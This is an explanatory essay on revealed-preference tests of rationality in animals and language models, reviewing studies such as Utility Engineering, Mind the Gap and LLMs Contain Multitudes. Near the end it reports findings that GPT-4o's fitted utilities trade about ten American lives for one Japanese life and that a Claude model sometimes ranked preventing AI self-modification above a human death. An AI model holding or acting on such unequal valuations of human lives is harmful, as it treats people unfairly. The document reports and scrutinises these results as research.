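The worm violates WARP only if it meets both conditions, which means turning away from the better food when that food becomes relatively denser. Katzen and colleagues prove more generally that, with two foods, an animal always satisfies GARP if the share of its pumps that goes to a food never falls when that food becomes relatively denser. The curve they fitted to the worms' choices had this property, so only the random noise they added could make the predictions violate GARP.

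A worm that swung its head evenly, whatever was in the water, would also pass, because the share of its pumps on each food would never change. The real worms made a larger share of their pumps on the better food when it was denser. Both kinds of worm would have scored perfectly on GARP, so we have to look at how the shares changed with the food's density to tell them apart.

The worms pumped at about the same rate in both streams. They ate more of one food by bending their heads further toward it, which kept their mouths there longer. Katzen and colleagues studied a pair of smell-sensitive neurons called AWC as a possible cause, because earlier research had shown that activating them cuts a head bend short. AWC became more active within seconds when the better food gave way to the other, so it could help pull the head back from the worse stream. The response was stronger in worms that had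 spent a day with both foods. Worms with a mutation that impairs AWC and one other pair of neurons still preferred the better food, but a day's experience no longer strengthened the preference.

The neuron AWC does not seem to represent how good each mixture of foods is. Its activity was unrelated to the utility function that fit the choices, to the share of pumps the worms spent on the better food, and to every other measure of food value the researchers tried. It was most active when the two foods were about equally dense. Other neurons might represent value, since the researchers recorded only from AWC, but the mechanism the researchers propose doesn't need a neuron that represents value. In that mechanism, some neurons shorten head bends and others lengthen them, depending on how the food differs from one side to the other, so the mouth spends more time on one side.

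Katzen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an animal that maximizes utility also maximizes subjective value, since "it is reasonable to maximize only what is valued". Sen had already given a counterexample in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. The mathematician Pierre de Fermat explained why light bends when it enters water by assuming that it takes the quickest path. Light travels more slowly in water than in air, so the quickest path from a lamp above a pond to a stone at the bottom is longer in the air and shorter in the water than a straight line. If each path's utility is the negative of its travel time, the light maximizes utility. Sen accepted that light minimizes its travel time, but denied that this is maximizing behaviour, because presumably light does not choose.

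A worm differs from a ray of light in ways that GARP doesn't measure. Newly hatched worms show no preference between the two foods, but come to prefer the better one after about a day of moving between them. Experience with the foods doesn't have this effect on worms that lack much of their dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. Pairing a less preferred food with cocaine or methamphetamine can make worms prefer it. In these cases, what happened to a worm while it was eating changed how it responded to the food later. This is better evidence than consistent choices that worms value food, at least in some minimal sense.

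We also don't know what the worms were maximizing. If they were trying to eat as much as possible, they would have fed only in the denser stream. If they were trying to grow as fast as possible, they would have made nearly the same choices, since worms grow only about 16 percent faster on the better food. Instead, they ate mixtures. Katzen and colleagues suggest that the two foods may contain different nutrients, or that worms keep checking the other side in case something better has appeared. They also mention that a worm may be unable to reverse a head bend quickly enough to stay on one side. If so, the utility function reflects the limits of the worm's movement as much as its food preferences.

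### Rats with budgets and monkeys with tokens

In the 1970s, the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and their colleagues gave individual rats a daily budget of lever presses, which the rats could use to get root beer or Collins mix, a sweet lemon drink. The researchers changed how much drink each press delivered and adjusted the number of presses so that the rat could still get what it had been drinking. The rats switched toward whichever drink had increased in amount per press, and experiments with pigeons gave similar results.

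Becker's random buyers did the same on average, so this result alone doesn't show that the rats cared what they drank. We learn more by comparing different goods. Random buyers on a fixed budget buy about half as much of any good when its price doubles. But rats don't treat all goods alike. Katzen and colleagues note that rats' demand for essentials such as food pellets and water is inelastic, meaning that they cut back by a smaller proportion than the price rises.

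In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to exchange metal tokens for food. When the researchers made one food cheaper and adjusted the number of tokens, the monkeys bought more of that food, as GARP requires. The monkeys then chose between two traders. One showed a single piece of apple and added another half the time, while the other showed two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave one and a half pieces on average, but the monkeys preferred the first trader.

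Chen and colleagues concluded that the monkeys, like people, dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Silberberg and colleagues (2008) argued in *On loss aversion in capuchin monkeys* that the monkeys were instead responding to differences in how long they waited for the food. A monkey that dislikes losing apple and one that dislikes waiting for it could both prefer the first trader every time. To find out which explanation is right, we would have to vary the delay and the apparent loss separately.

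Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) studied trade-offs in more detail in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory*. They repeatedly offered rhesus monkeys a choice between two bundles, each containing amounts of two drinks. By changing the amounts until a monkey chose each bundle half the time, they found how much of one drink it would give up to get more of the other. They drew each monkey's indifference curves by connecting the bundles it chose equally often. The curves didn't cross, and they predicted choices that the researchers had not used to draw them. The monkeys' choices were also transitive and satisfied WARP when the number of options changed.

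Because the same monkeys chose many times, this is much stronger evidence about individuals than the worm experiment. Brain recordings add to it. Katzen and colleagues describe earlier work in which some neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, fired according to the value of the juice the monkey chose. They looked for the same relationship in AWC and didn't find it. So worms and monkeys may both choose as if they maximize utility, but the recordings suggest they do it differently.

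### Bees, jays and slime mould

Most animal experiments use no prices and only look for circles in choices between pairs. With three options, passing this test tells us little about an individual animal. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* (2013), female fish saw three males in pairs, and the researchers counted the male each female spent more time near as her preference. The preferences of 36 of the 40 females formed no circle. If all 40 had chosen at random, about 30 would have passed, and a result as high as 36 would have been unlikely. The group therefore probably wasn't choosing at random, but we can't tell which of the 36 had a stable ranking.

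Some animals do choose in circles. Sharoni Shafir's *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) reported this in bees choosing between artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. A bee could easily choose this way if it compares two flowers mainly by nectar when the nectar differs a lot, and mainly by depth when it doesn't. It might take the shallower flower whenever two flowers hold nearly the same amount, but still prefer the deepest and fullest flower to the shallowest and emptiest.

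The same species of worm that passed GARP with bacteria can fail with smells. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) gave worms pairs of attractive chemicals and found that they reliably preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers trace this circular preference to the way one smell changes a neuron's response to another. The worms' consistent choices of food would not have led us to expect this circle.

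Other failures appear only when there is a third option. Researchers usually record how often an animal takes each option, so they use versions of the consistency conditions that apply to proportions. Under *regularity*, adding an option never makes an animal take one of the old options more often. The *constant-ratio rule* is stricter and requires the ratio between the old options to stay the same. Suppose a bird takes A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, and when C is added, it takes C 20 percent of the time. The constant-ratio rule requires 48 percent for A and 32 percent for B. Regularity also allows other splits, such as 55 and 25.

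In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) found that adding an unattractive third option changed how both species chose between the other two. Bateson (2002) found a milder effect in starlings. The starlings' choices did not violate transitivity or regularity, but they favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when a third option was available.

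Researchers often explain decoy effects in people by saying that the chooser weighs reasons or fears regret. This is hard to believe of *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled slime mould that has no neurons and spreads toward food and away from light. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2011) offered it patches that differed in food quality and brightness. Its choices between pairs fit a ranking, but its preferences changed when a third patch was available. They concluded that it evaluates patches by comparing them with one another, and that living things in general may choose this way. If so, a decoy effect in an animal isn't evidence that it thinks like a person, just as passing GARP isn't.

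### When is a circle really a circle?

An animal offered the same two options many times rarely takes the same one every time. Researchers often say that it prefers whichever option it takes more than half the time. But by this standard, an animal can seem to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even if it has a coherent ranking of all three at each moment.

Suppose a starling spends a third of its time with each of these rankings, best first:

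- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Suppose an animal switches equally among three rankings, which are A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will take A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Majority voting produces circles in the same way. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences. If an animal always chooses by some ranking, however often the ranking changes, the percentages for the three choices can't add up to more than 200. Three results of 60 percent look like a circle, but they add up to only 180, so changing rankings could produce them.

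Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reexamined data from more than 20 studies of people and animals that had supposedly shown intransitive preferences, and concluded that unambiguous evidence was lacking. Regenwetter, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2021) later wrote *(Ir)rationality of Animal Choice?*, a guide for animal researchers to the conceptual and statistical problems. Iwanir and colleagues considered one of these problems in their study of worms, and reported that the circular preferences they found did not come from combining worms with different rankings.

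The same caution applies to passes, because an animal whose majority choices contain no circle may still lack a single, lasting ranking. If it holds one ranking 60 percent of the time and the reverse 40 percent of the time, its majority choices will always follow the first ranking.

### Hunger between tests

A person who prefers soup before dinner and coffee after it hasn't made a mistake. Experimenters can try to test people in the same condition each time and describe the options in words. But animals have to learn what each option offers by trying it, often hundreds of times, and what they eat while learning can change what they want.

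In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) tested this with starlings. The birds chose between a large meal after a long wait and a small meal after a short one. Sometimes there was also a decoy, which offered less food per second of waiting than either. The table gives amounts and waits in the proportions the researchers used. Its last column includes the 60-second wait between meals.

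| Option | Units of food | Wait before eating | Food per minute overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large meal | 5 | 10 seconds | 4.3 |
| Quick meal | 2 | 4 seconds | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 seconds | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 seconds | 0.9 |

A bird that trains with the slow decoy eats more than one that trains with the small decoy. If the two birds later choose differently between the large and quick meals, it may be because one is hungrier.

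The researchers first left out the decoys and gave the birds extra food to imitate their effect. Birds that had eaten less preferred the large meal more strongly. The same pattern appeared in a group of six birds that trained with the decoys and got no extra food to compensate, though the statistical evidence was borderline. In a second group of six, the researchers equalized how much the birds ate, and no difference appeared. They also compared choices within the same stage of training, when a bird had eaten the same amount whether or not the decoy was on offer, and found that the decoy's presence made no significant difference. With only six birds in each group, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but the results fit hunger much better than the idea that the extra option confused the birds.

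Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger could also explain some earlier results. In one experiment, gray jays that had been choosing between two options of one raisin each later took more risk to get three raisins than jays that had been choosing between one raisin and three. By then the first group had collected about 25 raisins each and the second about 62, so the first may have needed food more. A bird's needs can affect its attitude to risk in another way. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of energy to survive the night and can take either 4 units for certain or an even chance of 8 or nothing. If it already has 6, it should take the certain 4. If it has only 3, it should gamble, because 4 more would not be enough to survive.

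People may also respond to such thresholds. *Foraging in a non-foraging task* (2024) simulated people who had to earn a minimum number of points to "survive". They did best by gambling more when the environment was poorer or they needed more points. Someone who wanted only the highest average score would have no reason to adjust how much they gambled. The study argues that the need to survive better explains the changes in real people's willingness to gamble than a fixed taste for risk does.

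Hunger can also make choices more consistent, according to *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017). When a monkey called Ada was full, some of her choices between foods formed circles. She faced each pair twice, and an animal that doesn't care which of two foods it gets has a 50% chance of choosing the same one twice. So a few of Ada's apparent preferences may have been accidents, which would be more common when she wasn't hungry.

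Hunger doesn't explain every inconsistency, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim it does. They also point out that its effects are hard to predict. Their hungrier starlings were more willing to wait for a large meal, but in other studies hungrier animals were more impatient. A researcher who brings in hunger only after seeing the results could therefore explain almost anything, like an economist who invents a norm to fit a guest's choices. To test whether hunger explains an inconsistency, the researcher has to control how much the animals eat and check whether the inconsistency disappears.

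### A circle that pays

An animal can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A and still maximize its fitness, even if its hunger never changes. In *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed that this can happen when a forager's current options contain information about its future.

| Seed | Energy | Time to eat | How often the bird finds one, where they grow |
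|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 1 minute | About every 20 minutes |
| Medium | 4 | 2 minutes | Whenever it looks |
| Large | 5 | 3 minutes | About every 20 minutes |

Suppose each place has only two kinds of seed, and a small or large seed is gone by the time the bird has eaten something else. Where there are small and medium seeds, the bird should take a small one when it finds one. It gets 3 units from the small seed in the first minute and 2 from a medium seed in the second, for a total of 5, compared with 4 if it spends both minutes on a medium seed. Where there are medium and large seeds, it should take the medium one, because one and a half medium seeds provide 6 units in the three minutes it takes to eat a large seed. But where there are small and large seeds, it should take the large one if it finds both at once, because the bird would probably spend the two minutes saved by eating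 the small seed waiting.

The bird therefore chooses small over medium, medium over large, and large over small, and gets more energy than it would by following any fixed ranking. Adding medium seeds to a place with small and large ones would also make it switch from large to small, which violates regularity and alpha. Like the diner who hears about the frog's legs, the bird learns from the menu, in its case how to value its time. If we described each option as a seed and the kind of place it came from, its choices would no longer form a circle.

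McNamara, Trimmer and Houston made a similar argument in 2014 in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains it with a property developer who renovates one house at a time. House B may be a better purchase than house A when only those two are available, but a third house may make A the better one to start with, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate. In BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, Trimmer says people who saw such behaviour in animals had simply assumed it was not optimal.

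An experimenter could easily turn the bird's good rule into a bad one by offering a random pair of seeds every ten minutes, whatever the bird took last time. A medium seed would no longer help predict what comes next, and the bird would have time to finish any seed before the next offer, so it should always take the larger one. A bird that kept choosing as it did in the wild would lose energy by taking small over medium and medium over large. Houston, McNamara and Steer argue in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may work equally well where an animal evolved, but some of them may work very badly in a new setting such as a laboratory.

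### Three meanings of "rational"

The zoologist Alex Kacelnik, one of the researchers in the starling study, distinguished three kinds of rationality that people often confuse when they discuss animals. *Economic rationality* is consistency between choices. *Biological rationality* means choosing in ways that promote an animal's fitness, which includes its own reproduction and its effect on the reproduction of relatives. *Psychological rationality* means reaching a decision by good reasoning, whatever the decision is. Katzen and colleagues point out that none of the three requires either of the others.

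The bird with the seeds is biologically rational, but its choices are not economically rational. The worms' average choices were economically rational, but the worms don't seem to have grown as much as they could have on their food, and nothing in their mechanism looks like reasoning. A polite guest may reason well and still violate alpha.

Huneman and Martens (2017) examine how natural selection could produce animals that are biologically rational but economically irrational. They argue that such cases are less paradoxical than they look, because we can often redescribe the choices so that they break no axiom. But we can't ask animals what they take the options to be, so we usually have to work out the right description from their ecology.

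What an animal consistently maximizes also may not be fitness. Birch (2015) notes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that many biologists treat organisms as if they were trying to maximize their fitness, while population geneticists are much more doubtful that natural selection maximizes it. To find out whether an animal's choices promote its fitness, we have to measure survival or offspring as well as choices.

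*Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017) tested whether male flies choose mates consistently. Males met pairs of females from ten inbred lines, which make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. If the males had mated at random, on average a quarter of those sets would have formed circles, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, but the results fit a single ranking of all ten lines. Males that mated with higher-ranked females also had more offspring. This is evidence of biological rationality, which the ranking alone could not provide.

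Even so, the ranking might reflect the choices of both sexes, because some females may have been more willing to mate than others. The ranking largely held when the researchers impaired the males' sight or smell, but not when they impaired both. A male could therefore follow a ranking that gives him as many offspring as possible by responding only to how females look, smell and behave, without wanting offspring.

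## How consistent are the choices of language models?

Researchers can ask a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, each question in a new session with no memory of the last one. They can therefore ask thousands of questions under the same conditions and repeat any of them to see whether the answer changes. A starling, by contrast, gets hungrier or fuller during an experiment, which can change what it wants.

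In an early test in 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues asked GPT, OpenAI's language model, to divide budgets in choices about risk, time, sharing and consumption. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers were highly consistent, sometimes more so than people's. A model that split every budget in half would get a perfect score for consistency.

Later results are more mixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that GARP results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It also notes that GARP was designed for one agent with explicit budgets, whereas these tests treat a prompt as the budget and the text that follows as the purchase. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests giving a model one role for a whole batch of questions and checking consistency only within that role. A model can play a thrifty student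 and then a rich collector, and we wouldn't expect one utility function to fit both.

### From forced choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used outcomes instead of budgets. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They call the answers stated preferences because the model only reports a preference, and its choice does not bring about either outcome.

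A model's answers are partly random, so the researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also asked it with the order of the two outcomes swapped, and pooled the results. If a model picks the fall in poverty ten times out of ten in one order and eight times out of ten in the other, its pooled preference for that outcome is 90 percent.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers first asked about a random selection of pairs and estimated the outcomes' utilities from the answers. They then focused on pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few questions.

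To estimate the utilities, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve. For outcome x, the curve has an average μ_x and a standard deviation σ_x, which measures how widely the utility varies. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so the probability that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

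Here Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and a kayak has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The square root is then 1, so the model should pick the horse with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent.

The formula gives x more than a 50 percent chance exactly when x has the higher average. Any set of averages puts the options in a single ranking, so it cannot reproduce a circle of majority preferences. If the fitted utilities correctly predict choices the researchers held back from the fitting, the model's choices must be close to one ranking.

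Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. The more capable models answered more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. These models also produced fewer circles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a circle, compared with 25 percent for a chooser that flips a coin. A chooser with a real ranking would produce circles at about the same rate if it made a mistake in one of every hundred choices.

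The researchers also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. This held even when the model had to infer the probabilities, as with the result of an election.

Newer models have given similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, in four subject areas. The fitted rankings predicted 94 percent of the held-back choices on average, and at least 89 percent for every model and subject. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), models chose between tasks instead of comparing descriptions of the world, and the more capable models again chose more coherently.

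Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". Besides a low rate of circles, they found that the utilities they estimated for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, stayed much the same when they asked the questions in six languages other than English, added typing errors, replaced the labels A and B, or put long extracts from software projects before the questions. A ranking based on a rule such as alphabetical order would change in translation, so GPT-4o's ranking must depend on what the descriptions mean.

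For some of the models, they also used simple formulas called linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processed the description. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. This resembles the search for neurons that track the value of food, which succeeded in monkeys and failed with the worm's AWC neurons. But a successful probe shows only that the ranking can be predicted from the activity, and the model may not use that information when it chooses.

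A low rate of circles is also easier to achieve when the outcomes on a list are very different from each other than when they are similar. Three outcomes drawn at random from the 500 might be an asteroid impact, $10 and a cure for a disease. Almost any system that has learned how people talk about good and bad events will put these in the same order every time.

### When the model must pick a side

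Some models keep answering "A" when the two outcomes swap places. Mazeika and colleagues give an example of GPT-4o choosing between a car and different amounts of money.

| Amount of money | Choice when the money is A | Choice when the car is A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $3,000 | Money | Car |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

Changing the order of the options leaves the options themselves the same, so it is only framing in Sen's sense, and GPT-4o's answers about $3,000 look inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues think the model was expressing indifference in the only way the question allowed. Pooling the answers from both orders turns them into a 50 percent preference for each option. In many models, this made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

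This is good evidence that the model has no firm preference at $3,000, but it doesn't show that the two options are equally good by the model's standards. The model might be unable to compare them, like the person with two job offers. To find out, a researcher could raise the amount to $3,010 and check whether the model then takes the money.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. In one version, the models had to pick one of the two values. In the other, they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and they did so in 48 to 100 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model.

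The new answers change the menu itself, so the change in the model's answer isn't a framing effect, and it doesn't violate alpha either. A model that answers "Depends" when it can, and "truthfulness" when it must pick a value, is like someone who takes the orange from a full bowl and the apple once the orange has gone. But an observer who saw only the forced answers would record a preference for truthfulness that the model doesn't report when "Depends" is available.

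We can't assume that models would have answered "depends" to half of the forced choices in *Utility Engineering* if they had been allowed to. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case, but $10,000 is better than $10 in nearly every case. Neutral answers would probably be most common where the outcomes are close or hard to compare, and we learn the most about a model's particular values from those comparisons.

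Mahajan and colleagues also ranked the 16 values by the models' choices in 3,000 imaginary dilemmas, then measured how well this ranking matched the one from the direct comparisons. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relationship. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers in the direct comparisons, because the researchers left those answers out of the ranking, which removed the weakest preferences. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many did so so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. The same model can therefore seem to follow its declared values or ignore them, depending on which answers the researchers allow.

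### The order holds better than the amounts

A forced choice shows which of two outcomes a chooser prefers, but many uses of a utility function also require the strength of that preference. Some software uses a language model to estimate what a customer would pay for various products and then picks the best offer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such estimates are consistent with one another.

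Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a direct flight and $330 for one with a stop. The direct flight costs $300 and the other costs $250, so the traveller would gain $100 from the direct flight and $80 from the other, which makes the direct flight better by $20. We then ask the model how much the price of the flight with a stop would have to change to make the two equally attractive. To be consistent, it should answer that the price must fall by $20. If it answers that the price could rise by $15, that implies the flight with a stop is better, while its earlier estimates favour the direct flight.

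Ford and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. Each prompt included a short description of what the customer wanted. There were three descriptions for each type of product, which made nine sets of questions. The researchers asked each question 15 times and compared the average answers, using a statistical test to allow for the remaining randomness.

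For five of the six models, no utility function could reproduce the model's average answers in any of the nine sets. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, the researchers could rule out a single utility function in only four sets. Qwen also had the largest errors for hotels, so it probably did better on the test because noise in its answers made inconsistencies harder to detect. The best-fitting utilities missed the average answers by 2 to 6 percent of a typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels.

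The two kinds of question gave significantly different estimates in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, but the estimates clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2 to 13 percent. Ford and colleagues also compared offers in steps, such as A to B and B to C, and checked whether the two differences added up to the model's direct answer about A and C. The failure rate ranged from 6 percent for Qwen to 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, but the errors were generally smaller than in the first test, and the two results rarely favoured opposite offers.

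The customer, the products and the prices were the same in both kinds of question, so most of this sensitivity looks like framing. Some of it might be justified, because the test assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the customer, which may not be true of someone on a tight budget. The study also has no human comparison, and people's answers about what they would pay are known to vary with the question. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so their errors are evidence about how well they form such estimates, and only indirectly about any values of their own.

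A model can therefore rank options in almost the same order each time but give inconsistent answers about how much better one is than another. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, where they repeated the *Utility Engineering* procedure with 50 outcomes and five models. They asked the questions on their own, then asked them again as part of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The models could reason about the task before choosing.

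The five contexts produced similar overall rankings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and outcomes involving animals and human lives were among the least stable. The exchange rates between outcomes, calculated from the ratio of their utilities, changed more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money equivalent to a human life nearly doubled from one context to another.

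These shifts matter because exchange rates produced some of the most striking claims in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues calculated, for example, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A typical twofold or threefold shift wouldn't erase a tenfold gap, and Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o. But their results show that an exchange rate measured with bare questions may not hold when the model is doing something else. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

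In a related test, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to compare countries by qualities such as culture and democracy. Changing the writing task significantly altered its choices in 37 percent of tests, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing the question.

Whether a change of writing task is just framing depends on which question the model was answering, just as whether the child pointed correctly depended on the question about height. If the model was judging which state of the world is better, the task is irrelevant, because a death in Kenya is equally bad whether the model is writing a news article or a school essay. If it was choosing what would suit the article or essay, the task matters, and a writer could choose differently for each without changing their mind. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate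 of what the user expects.

Greater capability doesn't seem to remove this sensitivity. In these tests, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive to the writing task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive. A more capable model may be more consistent within one context and better at detecting changes in context.

### Cues that tell the model something

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Before the question, they added a cue that presented the purchase either as a treat or as something practical. They used five pairs of cues.

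| Subject of the cue | Treat | Practical |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Curiosity, or thoughts of an upgrade | Replacing a product without overpaying |
| Shop | A specialist page with staff picks | A comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | A gift card or store credit | A checking account |
| Justification | A treat after a small reward | An ordinary purchase |
| Focus | How the product would improve the experience | How to complete the purchase |

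Every model chose the premium version more often with the treat cues, and the average model did so more than twice as often. Sun and colleagues designed the cues to leave the usefulness of the products unchanged, which would make this a framing effect, but that is hard to accept for some of the cues. A buyer who says they want to avoid overpaying has told the model about their aims, and a good shopping assistant should respond by suggesting the cheaper jam. Like the frog's legs on the diner's menu, the cue contains information that bears on the choice.

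The payment cue is much closer to pure framing, because the buyer keeps any unspent money either way. It also had the smallest effect, raising premium choices by 36 percent. The justification cue, which is almost a statement that the buyer wants something nice, raised them by 248 percent. So the average overstates how much the models respond to irrelevant details, though the payment result suggests that they do respond to some.

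The choices still followed price and quality. When the premium product became twice as expensive relative to the standard one, models chose it 15 percentage points less often, and when its relative quality doubled, they chose it 44 points more often. Sun and colleagues were testing a theory of human choice that predicts a treat cue will make buyers care less about price and more about quality. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, so although the models' choices moved in the same direction as people's, the reasons were apparently different.

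In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers about general principles with their choices in specific situations, but some of their prompts also change the facts. They ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then describe a self-driving car that can save five pedestrians by hitting two other people. Someone could consistently accept the first sacrifice and reject the second, because an extra person would die. They also ask whether people in general care more about looks than money when choosing partners, then tell the model that it is Peter and ask which of two women he likes. Peter's tastes may differ from those he attributes to other people. The average gap they report, about 0.37 for GPT-4.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, therefore combines the effects of framing with those of substantive changes.

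### Sharing a pot or trading a currency

Cook and colleagues gave models a version of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. A keeps the rest if B accepts and the whole pot if B refuses. A therefore makes the most money by offering nothing, but most of the models offered close to half.

The researchers then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader who holds a position worth $100,000 can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. The trader gets the discounted price if the buyer accepts and the full $100,000 if the buyer refuses. The trader's payoffs have the same structure as Player A's, and offering no discount again pays best. In this version, the models' offers were closer to zero, and the two Llama 4 models offered no discount.

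Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' preferences are easy to change. But the disguise also changes things that a fair-minded person would care about. In the game, two people must divide money that neither has earned. In the trade, the trader already owns the position, and the buyer is a financial institution with no special claim to a gift. Someone with a consistent sense of fairness could split the pot and refuse the discount. Under Broome's rule, the two offers count as different options, so the shift is a material change and not just a change of framing.

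The disguise may also have kept the models from recognizing a famous experiment. One model, Microsoft's Phi 4, justified an offer of 40 percent by saying that people commonly accept offers of that size. This is a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in the dictator game Player A loses nothing if the offer is refused. Phi 4 seems to have recalled research about a different game. If so, its generous offer came from a mistaken belief and is poor evidence that it dislikes inequality.

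The model's role mattered too. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1 percent of the pot when it advised Player A, but offered about 44 percent when the prompt described the game and told it to act as Player A. An adviser has a duty to the client that a player doesn't have, so this could be chooser dependence, like the guest who will accept the comfortable chair when offered it but won't take it. But when the prompt addressed the model directly as one of the players, it offered only about 16 percent. Its role and payoffs were the same in both player prompts, so the fall from 44 to 16 percent looks more like framing.

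In another test, Cook and colleagues told models to maximize their lifetime income while looking for a job. Each day, a model received unemployment benefit and a job offer with a stated wage. If it accepted, it would earn that wage permanently instead of the benefit. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage lower than the benefit, though larger models generally did so less often. We can call these choices mistakes without comparing them with any others, because Cook and colleagues had given the models a goal.

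## Do a model's consistent rankings guide what it does?

When a model reports that it would rather see 60 people saved than 60 cockroaches, the choice is hypothetical. People can also give such answers without acting on them. But someone who really wants to save elephants will probably recommend an elephant charity to friends, choose to work for it if they can, and try harder in a sponsored run that raises money for it. Several experiments in 2026 tested language models for similar effects by measuring a model's ranking in one task and checking whether it predicted what the model did in another.

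### Working for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman set up a test similar to the sponsored run. They used the seven models whose fitted rankings had predicted 94 percent of held-out choices on average. The outcomes were government policies and numbers of lives saved, listed by country, religion or species. On the species list, every model ranked saving 60 humans first and saving one cockroach in the bottom three.

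Each model then entered imaginary competitions to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical failure, or to translate a Chinese passage. In the prompt, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

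Excluding ties, the work done for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the time. With the margin of error, the range is 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so this is not distinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

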